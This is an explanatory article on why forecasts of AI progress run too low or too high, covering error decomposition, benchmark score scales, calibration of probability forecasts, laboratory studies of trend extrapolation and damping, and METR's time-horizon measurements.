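# When forecasts of AI progress run too slow or too fast

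## What it means to extend a trend too far or not far enough

Forecasts of AI progress are dated predictions of things that people can measure: how AI systems score on standard tests, how much computation developers spend on training them, how much money AI companies earn. Such forecasts have missed in both directions. In 2021 forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted that the best AI system would score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by June 2022, and the best system scored 50.3%, as Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in*. By contrast, a line that OpenAI had drawn through the growth of training computation implied a largest model of about 20,000 petaFLOPS-days by the time GPT-3 came out in 2020, and GPT-3 took about 3,600, according to Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*. (A petaFLOPS-day is what a machine doing a thousand trillion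 calculations a second gets through in a day.)

Trend extrapolation means forecasting a quantity by assuming that its past pattern of change will continue. For example, OpenAI found that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, and extrapolating that trend means assuming the doubling will continue at the same rate. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that this method cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus.

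A forecaster under-extrapolates by predicting less change than the continued trend implies. Over-extrapolation means predicting more change than the trend implies, or extending a trend that has little evidence for it, such as a line through two points. A trend break is a real change in the rate of progress, which makes even a faithful extrapolation wrong. Undershoot and overshoot mean only that the forecast turned out too low or too high, whatever the cause. A forecast that was too low does not by itself show that the forecaster did not believe the trend, which needs separate evidence.

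### Splitting a miss into two parts

For quantities that grow by multiplication, the natural unit of error is the doubling. If F is the forecast and O the outcome, the error is log2(F / O), which is negative when the forecast was too low. A forecast of 10 against an outcome of 40 is an error of −2 doublings. Now let T be the value that the trend, fitted to the data available on the day of the forecast, implies for the target date. Then

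log2(F / O) = log2(F / T) + log2(T / O)

The term log2(F / T) measures how far the forecaster departed from the trend. For a growing quantity, it is negative when the forecaster under-extrapolated and positive when they went beyond the trend. The term log2(T / O) measures how far the trend departed from what happened, and it is the whole error for a forecaster who followed the trend exactly.

The error in the GPT-3 forecast came entirely from the trend. The forecast was the fitted line, so log2(F / T) is zero, and log2(T / O) is about +2.5, meaning the trend overshot the outcome by about 2.5 doublings, or roughly eight months of growth at the old pace. The number was not quite a firm prediction. Lohn and Musser extended the line to argue that it would soon break, and OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the source of the 3.4-month doubling time, had cautioned that past trends could not show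 how long this one would last.

Whether forecasters extended a trend too far or not far enough can depend on which trend is used, as forecasts of AI companies' revenue show. In a survey analysed by the research group Epoch AI, the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion. The outcome was $30.4 billion, so the forecast was 0.93 doublings too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure, and that many of them assumed revenue would grow two to three times a year. Tripling the corrected starting figure of $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion. The forecast was 0.26 doublings below that trend, and actual revenue was 0.66 above it. If the trend was instead a doubling every year, it gives $12.8 billion, which puts the forecast 0.32 doublings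 above the trend and actual revenue 1.25 above it. On either trend, most of the miss came from revenue growth speeding up.

A forecast can be too low because the forecaster didn't extend the trend far enough or because progress outpaced the trend. The same survey may have an example of the first. The median forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 62%, but the best score reached 82%. After reading the written rationales, Epoch AI guessed that some respondents had set aside the existing trend and expected the test to be hard, though others expected companies to withhold high scores. As an example of the second, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models on a single scale of capability, calculates that someone who faithfully extended the trend in September 2024 would still have slightly underestimated the progress that followed.

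When a quantity is falling, a forecast that under-extrapolates the trend comes out too high because it predicts too little change. For example, Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recounts that the United Nations has repeatedly projected that declining birth rates would level off, but they kept declining at a steady rate.

The split also requires an existing trend. When forecasters predicted MATH scores in 2021, the test was new and the best score was 6.9%. The total error was −2 doublings, but any T would be based on almost no data, so nobody can say with confidence how much of the error was the forecasters' fault.

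### The scale can decide the verdict

Many of the scored forecasts concern benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which evaluators score AI systems. Six of them matter most here:

- MATH: mathematics contest problems that call for a written answer, with no options to choose from.
- MMLU: multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level.
- FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check.
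- SWE-bench Verified: 500 programming problems from real Python projects, which human annotators checked for errors.
- Cybench: tasks from professional "capture the flag" contests, in which competitors find and exploit flaws in software.
- LiveCodeBench Pro: difficult competitive-programming problems, drawn from contests such as the programming olympiads.

When a benchmark is scored from 0% to 100%, "the trend continues" can mean more than one thing. On an invented benchmark, the best system scores 5% one year, 10% the next and 20% the year after. Repeating the latest gain of ten percentage points each year gives 40% two years after that, and repeating the average gain of 7.5 points gives 35%. If the score keeps doubling, it reaches 80%. Forecasting by doublings is extrapolation on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications and steady doubling makes a straight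 line.

A third forecaster works with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A score of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and 20% means 1 to 4, so the odds grew 4.75-fold in two years. Another 4.75-fold rise brings them to about 1.19 to 1, a score of 54%. Equal steps on the log-odds scale, which is the logarithm of these odds, multiply the odds by the same factor, and the score never reaches 100% no matter how many steps are added.

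| What continues | One year on | Two years on | Three years on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of 10 percentage points a year | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Doubling of the score every year | 40% | 80% | 160% |
| Growth of the odds, about 2.2-fold a year | 35% | 54% | 72% |

Suppose a forecaster predicts 55% for the second year. That is far too fast by the percentage-point line, which is fifteen points lower, and far too slow by the doubling line, which is twenty-five points higher. On the log-odds scale it is almost exactly on trend. All three trends extend the same record.

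The early data barely distinguish the doubling line from the log-odds line. When a score is small, the chance of failure is close to 1, so the odds and the score are nearly equal. The lines diverge only as the score climbs, which is when an earlier forecast can be checked.

The doubling line cannot hold for long, because it leads to an impossible score of 160%. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the S-curve that capped scores follow instead. A system far weaker than the test scores near zero, then the score climbs steeply as capability approaches the test's difficulty and flattens once capability is well past that level. Flattening near the top is therefore not evidence that the trend has broken. In the invented example, the yearly growth in odds that lifts a score from 35% to 54% would lift a score of 95% by less than three percentage points.

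The lowest and highest scores a system can realistically get on a benchmark are not always 0% and 100%. Guessing earns points on a multiple-choice test, and faulty questions can make a perfect score unattainable. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its three lower tiers, so even a perfect system could expect to score only about 57% on those tiers. Epoch AI rescales such scores before comparing them.

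Of the three scales, log-odds has the strongest support for capped scores, though the evidence is not conclusive. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, took six systems with scores on both MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro and fitted a line from the old scores to the new. A slope of 1 would mean that the harder test shifts every system by the same amount, so that gains on one test carry over to the other. The slope was 0.98 on the log-odds scale and 1.04 on the probit scale, a similar scale based on the bell curve, against 1.31 in percentage points and 1.98 on the logarithmic scale. With only six systems, however, the comparison had a good chance of detecting only departures of about 25% or more from a slope of 1. Costa adds that a cap on scores does not by itself make either S-shaped scale the right one.

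A change in the test can also look like a change in the trend. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, measures the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes at a given success rate. For seven systems that METR measured on both an older and a newer version of its tasks, Costa found that one doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new. An analyst who joined the two series would see progress accelerate at the join even if the systems had improved at a constant pace.

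Because benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, it often makes sense to use odds instead of scores in the error formula. The 2022 forecast error on MATH, for example, is 2.0 doublings when measured in scores and 2.8 when measured in odds.

### Reading direction from a probability forecast

Forecasters in tournaments usually submit a probability distribution over the possible outcomes. Its median is the value they think the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. The share of probability they placed below the actual outcome shows whether their forecast leaned high or low. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) checked his own predictions for June 2023 this way. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he had leaned slightly high on MATH and somewhat low on MMLU, though neither result surprised him much.

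A single outcome's position in the forecast distribution proves little, because even an ideal forecaster should see one outcome in ten land above the 90th percentile. Over many questions, a well-calibrated forecaster's outcomes spread evenly, with a tenth of them in each tenth of the distribution. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) explains how to read departures from that even spread in a histogram. If the bars rise steadily towards one end, the forecasts are biased. When they rise towards the high end, outcomes kept exceeding expectations. A U shape means the distributions were too narrow, so outcomes kept falling in the tails on both sides, and a hump in the middle means they were too wide.

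The same authors describe a bias score between −1 and 1 that measures the direction of a forecast's error. It amounts to the probability the forecaster placed above the outcome minus the probability placed below it, so a forecast whose whole distribution lay below the outcome scores −1. Steinhardt's MATH forecast scores +0.18 and his MMLU forecast −0.32.

Tournament reports often give credible intervals. A 90% credible interval is a range that the forecaster believes has a 90% chance of containing the outcome, usually running from the 5th percentile to the 95th. About nine in ten such intervals should contain the outcome. If fewer do, the forecaster was overconfident, and the side on which the misses fell shows whether the forecasts were too low or too high. A forecasting site can also narrow an interval. Eli Lifland, who forecast on Hypermind in 2021, complained in a comment on *AI forecasting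 one year in* that the site sometimes limited how wide a distribution could be. He thought the MATH result would very probably have landed above his 95th percentile even without the limit.

AI forecast questions about the same year are not independent, because a single strong model can raise results on several benchmarks at once. Ten outcomes that land high in their forecast distributions may therefore reflect a single surprise. This correlation is why Bosse and colleagues advise against formal tests of calibration in most applied work. Pooling questions can also hide bias, since a forecaster who forecasts too low on benchmarks and too high on economic effects may look unbiased on average.

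Judging a forecast requires settling what the outcome was. Forecasters call this step resolution, and a good question fixes the rules for it in advance. For MATH, the outcome was the highest credibly claimed accuracy of any AI system on 30 June of the year in question, with no calculators and no training on the test problems. The calculator rule mattered because the best qualifying score in June 2023 was 69.6%, and within weeks a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3%. In a comment on *AI forecasting two years in*, a reader objected that the question's text on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, seemed to allow that result. The reply was that code makes it possible to solve many contest problems by searching through a thousand possible answers.

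Dates can matter even more. The 50.3% result on MATH appeared on 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts came due. If it had appeared a day later, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been recorded as too high by nearly one doubling.

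## Laboratory experiments on how people extend trends

When a forecast of AI progress misses, it is hard to tell how much of the error came from the forecaster and how much from the outcome departing from the trend. Psychologists avoid this problem by generating a series from a rule they choose, showing people the early values and asking them to predict later ones. Apart from any random noise the experimenters add, the correct answer is the continued trend, so log2(T / O) in the error formula is zero and the remaining error comes from the forecaster.

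### Exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every period. In 1975 Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to extend such series by intuition, and their answers were far too low. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) illustrates the difficulty with an index that has values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 from 1971 to 1975. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, and the correct prediction for 1980 is 22,026.

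Wagenaar and Sagaria found that a simple model described the answers well. If the true series is y = e^(bx), people continue it as if it were

y = (α · e^(βb))^x

Here β is the share of the growth exponent that people take into account, and α is a general willingness to write down large numbers. A perfect extrapolator has both equal to 1. For most subjects, β was about 0.20 when they saw a table of numbers and about 0.04 when they saw a graph. Someone with a β of 0.20 and an α of 1 still expects the series to multiply, but by 1.22 each year instead of 2.72. Starting from 148, that person predicts 403 for 1980, which is 5.8 doublings too low.

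People extend exponential trends more accurately when the quantity is shrinking rather than growing. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students in Utrecht shrinking series such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, which should reach 3 five years later. The students had 30 seconds for each problem and were told to use intuition, not formulas. Among those who predicted the 1980 value, the median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter came close to the correct answers. Many growing quantities can also be expressed as shrinking ones. Population growth, for instance, is also a fall in the land available per person.

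*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) reports an experiment with 128 psychology students at Leiden in which adding data points did not improve forecasts. Some students saw the rise from 3 to 148 as three numbers (3, 20, 148), others as five, and others as seven (3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148). The correct continuation was about 8,100 in every case. Among students who believed the numbers covered five years, forecasts from three points were about three times as high as forecasts from seven. Wagenaar and Timmers's model, fitted to all the groups, implies forecasts of roughly 780 from three points, 440 from five and 320 from seven.

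The researchers' explanation is that people judge growth by the gaps between neighbouring values, which shrink as more values fill the same stretch. The fitted β was close to zero in all the groups, so the students who saw three points were no more sensitive to the growth rate than the others, only more willing to write large numbers. This improved their forecasts because everyone's were too low, but it would have made them worse on a series that was about to flatten. The experiment varied how many points covered the same stretch of growth, not how long a history people saw.

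How the experimenter describes growth greatly affects how people extend it. *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021) studied beliefs about epidemics by giving some subjects the daily growth rate of an infectious disease and others its doubling time. Both descriptions implied nearly the same outbreak.

| Growth described as | Correct answer | Median answer | Share of subjects biased |
|---|---|---|---|
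| 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubling every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |
| 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |

For the fast outbreak, the median answer was six doublings too low when subjects were given the daily growth rate and two doublings too low when they were given the doubling time. AI researchers often describe growth by its doubling time, as OpenAI did for training computation, so their readers get the description that reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

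Charts have a similar effect. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), 122 people each made predictions from 20 charts of an epidemic. They underestimated most when the vertical axis was linear and the epidemic was well advanced, and were much more accurate with a logarithmic axis. But in *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023), people who underestimated growth on a linear axis overestimated it on a logarithmic one, and many misread the axis's minor tick marks. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (2022), Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene had 521 people extend scatterplots. They extended straight lines accurately and with little bias, but underestimated noisy exponential curves. People therefore seem to struggle more with curvature than with extending patterns in general.

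People are also poor judges of their own skill at this. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, a paid experiment, participants strongly overestimated their accuracy.

### Trend damping

In other experiments, people under-extrapolate straight lines too. Psychologists call this trend damping. Eggleton observed it in 1982 and found that people tended to damp more when the data were noisier. Lawrence and Makridakis observed damping again in 1989. A standard explanation was that people start from the latest value and adjust too little for the trend.

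*Trend Damping* (Harvey and Reimers, 2013) compared insufficient adjustment with two other explanations. Subjects in the older experiments forecast many series in one sitting, so they may have pulled each forecast towards the average of the trends they had just seen. Or they may have learned from ordinary life to expect growth to slow down. Shallow and flattening trends can distinguish these explanations from insufficient adjustment. People who adjust too little will always forecast too little change, but people who lean towards a typical trend will forecast too much change when a series is shallower than usual, which Harvey and Reimers called anti-damping.

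Their first experiment ran online, and they analysed data from 662 people. Each played an adviser to a company, saw 50 past sales figures on a graph and clicked where they thought the next eight would fall. After every graph, the programme showed the true values and a score. People's forecasts were not steep enough for the steeply accelerating curves and too steep for the flattening ones. Both errors grew when the experimenters added more noise.

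In the second experiment, the researchers analysed data from 243 paid British participants. All the trends were straight lines, with slopes measured in pixels of screen height per sales period. One group saw only the five shallowest lines and another only the five steepest, so two lines appeared in both sets.

| True slope | Other lines in the set | Forecast slope, little noise | Forecast slope, much noise |
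|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | shallow | 0.89 | 1.20 |
| 3.0 | shallow | 2.80 | 2.78 |
| 3.0 | steep | 3.03 | 3.51 |
| 6.2 | steep | 5.42 | 4.89 |

People's forecasts were too steep for the shallowest line and too shallow for the steepest, and these errors were larger when the data were noisy. Forecasts for the same line also depended on which other lines people saw. When the data were very noisy, people extended a line of slope 3.0 at a slope of 2.78 if the other lines were shallow and 3.51 if they were steep. Insufficient adjustment cannot produce either result.

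Damping could still have been a side effect of showing people many graphs, so in the third experiment Harvey and Reimers showed each person only one and analysed 965 responses. With no earlier graphs to average, people still damped straight and accelerating trends. They also extended flattening curves too far, but this finding disappears if the analysis includes everyone the researchers excluded for extreme answers. People gave higher forecasts when the axis was labelled "profit" than when it was labelled "loss", perhaps out of optimism.

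Harvey and Reimers conclude that damping is an adaptation to the series people usually see. Populations, tumours, new technologies and energy use tend to grow quickly at first and level off as they run short of room or resources, so a forecaster who has only the early part of such a curve does well to expect less than the fitted trend implies. Lawrence and Makridakis had earlier remarked that damping "appears to reflect a good deal of common sense". Tests of statistical forecasts support this view. In 1985, Gardner and McKenzie compared straight-line trends with damped ones on 1,001 real series and found that damping improved forecasts at longer horizons. A later competition with 3,003 series gave the same result.

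If this is right, the under-extrapolation that looks like a mistake in the laboratory is often a correction in real forecasting. Experimenters make their trends continue, whereas trends fitted to real data overshoot on average. But damping a trend can still make a particular forecast worse, even if it helps on average. It would have improved OpenAI's trend line for training computation but worsened forecasts of AI companies' revenue in 2025.

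People's forecasts also depend on what they have lived through. In a 1983 study, Keren showed Canadians and Israelis four years of exponentially rising food prices and asked for forecasts. Both groups damped the trend, but the Israelis, who had experienced higher inflation, damped it much less. By the same reasoning, someone who has watched AI systems improve for a decade should damp an AI trend less than someone whose experience comes from slower fields. Whether that improves the forecast depends on whether the rapid growth lasts.

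### Striking evidence and reliable evidence

People also have to decide whether a few data points show a trend at all. Griffin and Tversky (1992), in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, proposed a general account of such judgments. They distinguished the strength of evidence, meaning how striking it is, from its weight, meaning how much of it there is or how credible its source is. A warm letter of recommendation is strong evidence, but it has little weight if the writer hardly knows the candidate. They argued that people respond mostly to strength and not enough to weight. This would make people overconfident when evidence is striking but thin, and underconfident when it is undramatic but plentiful.

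An early manuscript enclosed in Tversky's report *Decision Under Conflict* (1990) describes two studies, one showing overconfidence and the other underconfidence. In the first, 111 undergraduates gave probabilities for twelve events in the following two weeks, such as a football team's next results. Their average confidence was 77%, but they were right 62% of the time. In the second, 60 Stanford undergraduates predicted which statements they would choose in an opinion poll some months later. Their average confidence was 81%, but they were right 87% of the time. According to Tversky, the students were underconfident because people give too little weight to the large amount of evidence they have about themselves.

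*Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) illustrates the theory with a coin that lands on one side 70% of the time. The task is to say which side, and the strength of the evidence can be calculated exactly. One sample contains 4 heads in 5 flips, and another contains 32 heads in 60. Most people find the first sample more convincing.

Bayes' rule, which determines how far evidence should move a probability, gives a different answer. Suppose the two possibilities were equally likely at the start. Each head is 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33, times as likely if the coin favours heads as if it favours tails, and each tail is evidence of exactly the same size in the other direction. Heads and tails therefore cancel one for one, and only the difference between them counts:

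odds that the coin favours heads = (0.7 / 0.3)^(heads − tails)

With 4 heads and 1 tail, the difference is 3, the odds are 12.7 to 1, and the probability is 92.7%. With 32 heads and 28 tails, the difference is 4, the odds are 29.6 to 1, and the probability is 96.7%. The larger sample is stronger evidence, although only 53% of its flips are heads.

Still, it makes some sense to find 32 heads out of 60 unimpressive, because the calculation allows only two kinds of coin. If a fair coin were also possible, it would be the better explanation, since this result is about 34 times as likely with a fair coin as with one that lands heads 70% of the time. Experimenters can tell subjects which possibilities to consider, but nobody does this for a technology forecaster, who must also work out whether there is any trend at all.

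The theory helps to reconcile two older bodies of research. Psychologists who used large samples of moderate strength had found that people revised their beliefs too little. Tversky and Kahneman, who studied reactions to dramatic results from small samples, had found that people drew conclusions too boldly. Under the theory, both errors come from the same habit of attending to how extreme the results are and neglecting how many there are.

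### Noticing that a pattern has changed

Massey and Wu applied the same idea to sudden change, the laboratory counterpart of a trend break. Their experiment used two urns, one holding mostly red balls and the other mostly blue. A computer began by drawing from the red urn, and before each draw there was a fixed chance that it would switch permanently to the blue urn. Forty people at the University of Chicago each watched 18 sequences of ten draws and stated, after every ball, the probability that the switch had happened. They knew the contents of both urns and the chance of a switch, and they earned more for accurate answers.

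How strongly people should react to a blue ball depends heavily on those background numbers. If the blue urn is 60% blue, the red urn is 40% blue, and the prior chance of a switch is 2%, a blue first ball means the probability that a switch has occurred is only about 3%. With urns that are 90% and 10% blue and a 20% prior chance of a switch, it is 69%. Massey and Wu expected people to attend to the ball and neglect the system that produced it, which they call system neglect. People would then be more prone to overreact when signals are noisy and change is rare than when signals are clear and change is common.

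Subjects reacted too little to blue balls in eleven of the twelve combinations that Massey and Wu tested. The shortfall was largest in percentage points when signals were clearest and change was most frequent. In that case, a blue ball should typically have raised subjects' probability estimates by 23 points but raised them by 12. With the noisiest signals and the rarest change, estimates should have risen by 6 points but rose by 2. That shortfall was larger in proportion, so these averages alone do not settle which conditions produced the most underreaction.

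A model that Massey and Wu fitted to the answers gives better evidence. With 60/40 urns, a blue ball favours the blue urn by 1.5 to 1, but people responded as if the figure were about 2.1 to 1. With 90/10 urns the correct figure is 9 to 1, but people responded as if it were about 5.6 to 1. They also gave too much weight to a 2% chance of a switch and too little to a 20% chance. Feedback after each sequence reduced this neglect of the system early on, but much of it remained at the end. To check whether random errors in people's answers had created the pattern, Massey and Wu ran a second study in which different systems called for the same final probability, and the neglect appeared there too.

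System neglect predicts the direction in which errors shift from one environment to another, so it is compatible with people reacting too little in every environment or too much in every environment.

In *Overreaction in Expectations* (2023), Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues asked participants to forecast random series with no lasting trend. The series differed in persistence, the degree to which an unusual value carries over into the next period. When a series with a long-run average of 100 has just reached 120, the best forecast for the next period is 104 if a fifth of the deviation carries over and 120 if all of it does. Participants relied too much on the latest value, and the error was greater for forecasts further ahead and for less persistent series, in which jumps fade faster.

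Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found a similar pattern in abstract experiments, a more realistic experiment, and data from sports betting and financial markets. Their explanation is that people know which way a piece of evidence points but are unsure how far it should move them, so they tend towards a middling reaction, which is too much for a weak signal and too little for a strong one. The betting and financial data matter here because bettors and investors have money at stake and choose for themselves which information to consider.

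### From invented series to a real technology

The invented series in these experiments lack much of what a forecaster of AI would want to know. They have no underlying causes, while the growth of training computation depends on budgets, chip supply and electricity, and someone who understands these can judge when the trend might stop. Laboratory series also keep the same unit throughout, whereas AI benchmarks have ceilings and developers replace them when scores get close to the top. Finally, the experimenters chose which series to show, but people usually hear about a trend in AI because somebody found it striking enough to plot, so the trends they see are likely to be steeper than the ones nobody plotted.

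The subjects also differ from real forecasters. Many were students with 20 or 30 seconds per problem, and Timmers and Wagenaar told theirs not to use mathematics. A professional can fit a curve on a computer in a minute, which removes the arithmetic part of exponential growth bias. But the professional may still doubt a curve that leads to an enormous number, and that doubt is closer to damping.

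With those reservations, the experiments suggest that people will extend a trend too far when it is short, striking and poorly sourced. A dramatic jump in two or three results is strong evidence of little weight. The studies by Massey and Wu and by Afrouzi and colleagues also suggest that people will extend the trend too far if the results come from a noisy measure or the jump is of a kind that usually fades. The claim about poor sourcing has the weakest support, because it extends Griffin and Tversky's idea of credibility to time series, and none of the forecasting experiments here varied who supplied the numbers.

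The opposite prediction is that people will extend long, steady trends too little, especially exponential ones. Such trends are strong evidence, but no single new point is dramatic, and extending them produces a figure that looks absurd. Damping and exponential growth bias both push the forecast down. If Harvey and Reimers are right, however, some of this caution is justified, and a forecaster who predicts less growth than a long trend implies may end up closer to the outcome than one who follows it.

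The two predictions conflict when a trend is both short and very steep, as is common in AI. People would be expected to believe in such a trend too readily because it is striking, but also to damp it because it is steeper than most things they have seen. The experiments do not show which tendency is stronger. One possibility is that people who accept a steep new trend still extend it less than they should, while others dismiss it altogether, so a group's median forecast is too low even though some members' forecasts are much too high.

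These predictions are about differences between trends, so a group of forecasters who forecast too low on every AI question would neither confirm nor refute them. Testing them requires comparing trends that differ in length, steadiness and source, and checking whether the errors move from too high towards too low as the weight of evidence increases. A later section attempts this with forecasts of AI.

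## Forecasts made by fitting a curve

People in laboratory experiments extend a trend by eye. A formula can instead calculate a rate of change from past values and carry it forward, regardless of whether the result looks absurd. The result is T in the error formula, the value that the trend implies. Human forecasts of the same quantity can be compared with it, including those in the scored tournaments of the next section. Formulas make errors too, and for one simple kind of formula, statisticians can work out in advance how large those errors should be.

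### The random walk with drift

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, gathered cost records for 62 technologies and tested six formulas by hindcasting, which means forecasting from the data available in an earlier year and comparing the forecast with what happened. The best formula linked cost to cumulative production, but the simple assumption that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year was nearly as accurate.

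Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, turned the fixed-percentage rule into a statistical model, the random walk with drift, and applied it to 53 technologies. In this model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock of typical size K. Shocks have a lasting effect because each year's change starts from the previous year's value. The forecaster estimates the drift as the average yearly change over the m years on record and extends it τ years beyond the latest value.

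Such a forecast misses for two reasons. The shocks still to come pile up, and they contribute τK² to the expected squared error. The estimated drift is also a little wrong, because past shocks distorted it. Its expected squared error is K²/m, and extending the drift over τ years multiplies that by τ². Together:

expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Suppose K is half a doubling. With two years of data and a forecast five years ahead, the bracket is 5 + 25/2 = 17.5, and the typical error is 0.5 × √17.5, or 2.1 doublings, a factor of about four. With twenty years of data, the bracket is 5 + 25/20 = 6.25 and the typical error is 1.25 doublings, a factor of 2.4. For a forecast one year ahead, the typical errors are much closer, at 0.61 doublings with two years of data and 0.51 with twenty. The length of the record matters more as the forecast reaches further ahead. Once the forecast horizon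 τ exceeds the record length m, uncertainty about the rate causes more error than future shocks do.

The formula implies that a short record produces bigger misses in both directions, with no bias toward overshooting or undershooting. Short trends will overshoot on average only if there is another cause, such as people choosing the steepest ones to extend. The formula also assumes that the drift never changes, so it doesn't account for trend breaks. Farmer and Lafond found that shocks in neighbouring years tend to go in the same direction, which makes real errors larger than the simple version of the formula implies.

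### Why fading the trend often helps

The M competitions, which the statistician Spyros Makridakis began in 1982, test forecasting rules mostly on business, economic and demographic series. The organisers hide the last stretch of each series and score how well entrants forecast it from the rest. Both of the tests that favoured damped trends drew on these competitions.

A damped-trend method multiplies the latest trend by a number φ, between 0 and 1, once more for every step ahead:

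forecast τ steps ahead = latest level + (φ + φ² + … + φ^τ) × latest trend

If φ is 0.9 and the series has been gaining 10 a year, the method adds 9 in the first year, 8.1 in the second and 7.3 in the third, and the total gain never exceeds 90. In the 2000 competition, a rule called Theta did best overall. Hyndman and Billah showed in 2003 that Theta amounts to extending each series at half the slope of its fitted line.

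The τ²/m term is part of the explanation. These methods estimate the trend mainly from the latest values, so m is in effect small, and extending a noisy slope far ahead produces large errors. The remedy is to shrink the slope towards the typical slope of similar series. If the true drifts of comparable series scatter around zero with a spread of s, the best estimate is the measured drift times s² / (s² + K²/m). With s and K both equal to half a doubling, a two-year record keeps two thirds of its slope and a twenty-year record keeps 95%. The length of the record is the weight of evidence that, on Griffin and Tversky's account, people neglect.

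Harvey and Reimers's point that growth often levels off may not hold for technology costs. Farmer and Lafond's model does not damp the trend, and it described the forecast errors for their 53 technologies well. A forecaster of AI therefore has to decide, without a formula, whether a trend belongs with those that level off or with those that don't.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the AI trend that best suits these rules, because it has no ceiling at 100% and has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. Estimating a time horizon takes several steps.

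METR first times people on the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people are skilled contractors with about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts. The geometric mean averages the logarithms of the times, so one very slow person distorts it less than an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. The contractors have no prior context for the tasks, so METR thinks the lengths probably exceed what an expert doing similar work every day would need.

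An AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Next comes a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. In an analysis of its own statistical choices, METR gives the formula, which comes out most simply in odds:

odds of success = (h / t)^β

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the odds of success are even, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR finds the h and β that best fit the system's passes and failures, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For a system with an h of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, that is about 1 hour 11 minutes. If β were 1, it would be 3 hours.

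The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI system works, and AI agents usually finish much faster than people. A system's chance of success also varies among tasks as long as its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

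Finally, METR plots the horizons of the leading systems against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months over six years, with a range of one to four doublings a year depending on methodological choices. It projected that if the trend continued for another two to four years, AI agents would be able to do many week-long tasks.

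### The revised suite and its limits

At the end of January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. When METR re-measured 14 models, the long-run trend stayed the same, but the recent trend steepened.

| Models released | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
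|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days (old estimates for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The line became steeper because estimates fell at its early end and rose at its late end. The estimate for the first GPT-4, released in March 2023, fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, rose from 289 minutes to 320. The gap between them grew from 5.7 doublings to 6.5. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which fits Costa's finding that one doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one.

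The suite was also running out of hard tasks. People had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and no task was longer than 30 hours. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it posted a notice that readings above 16 hours were unreliable.

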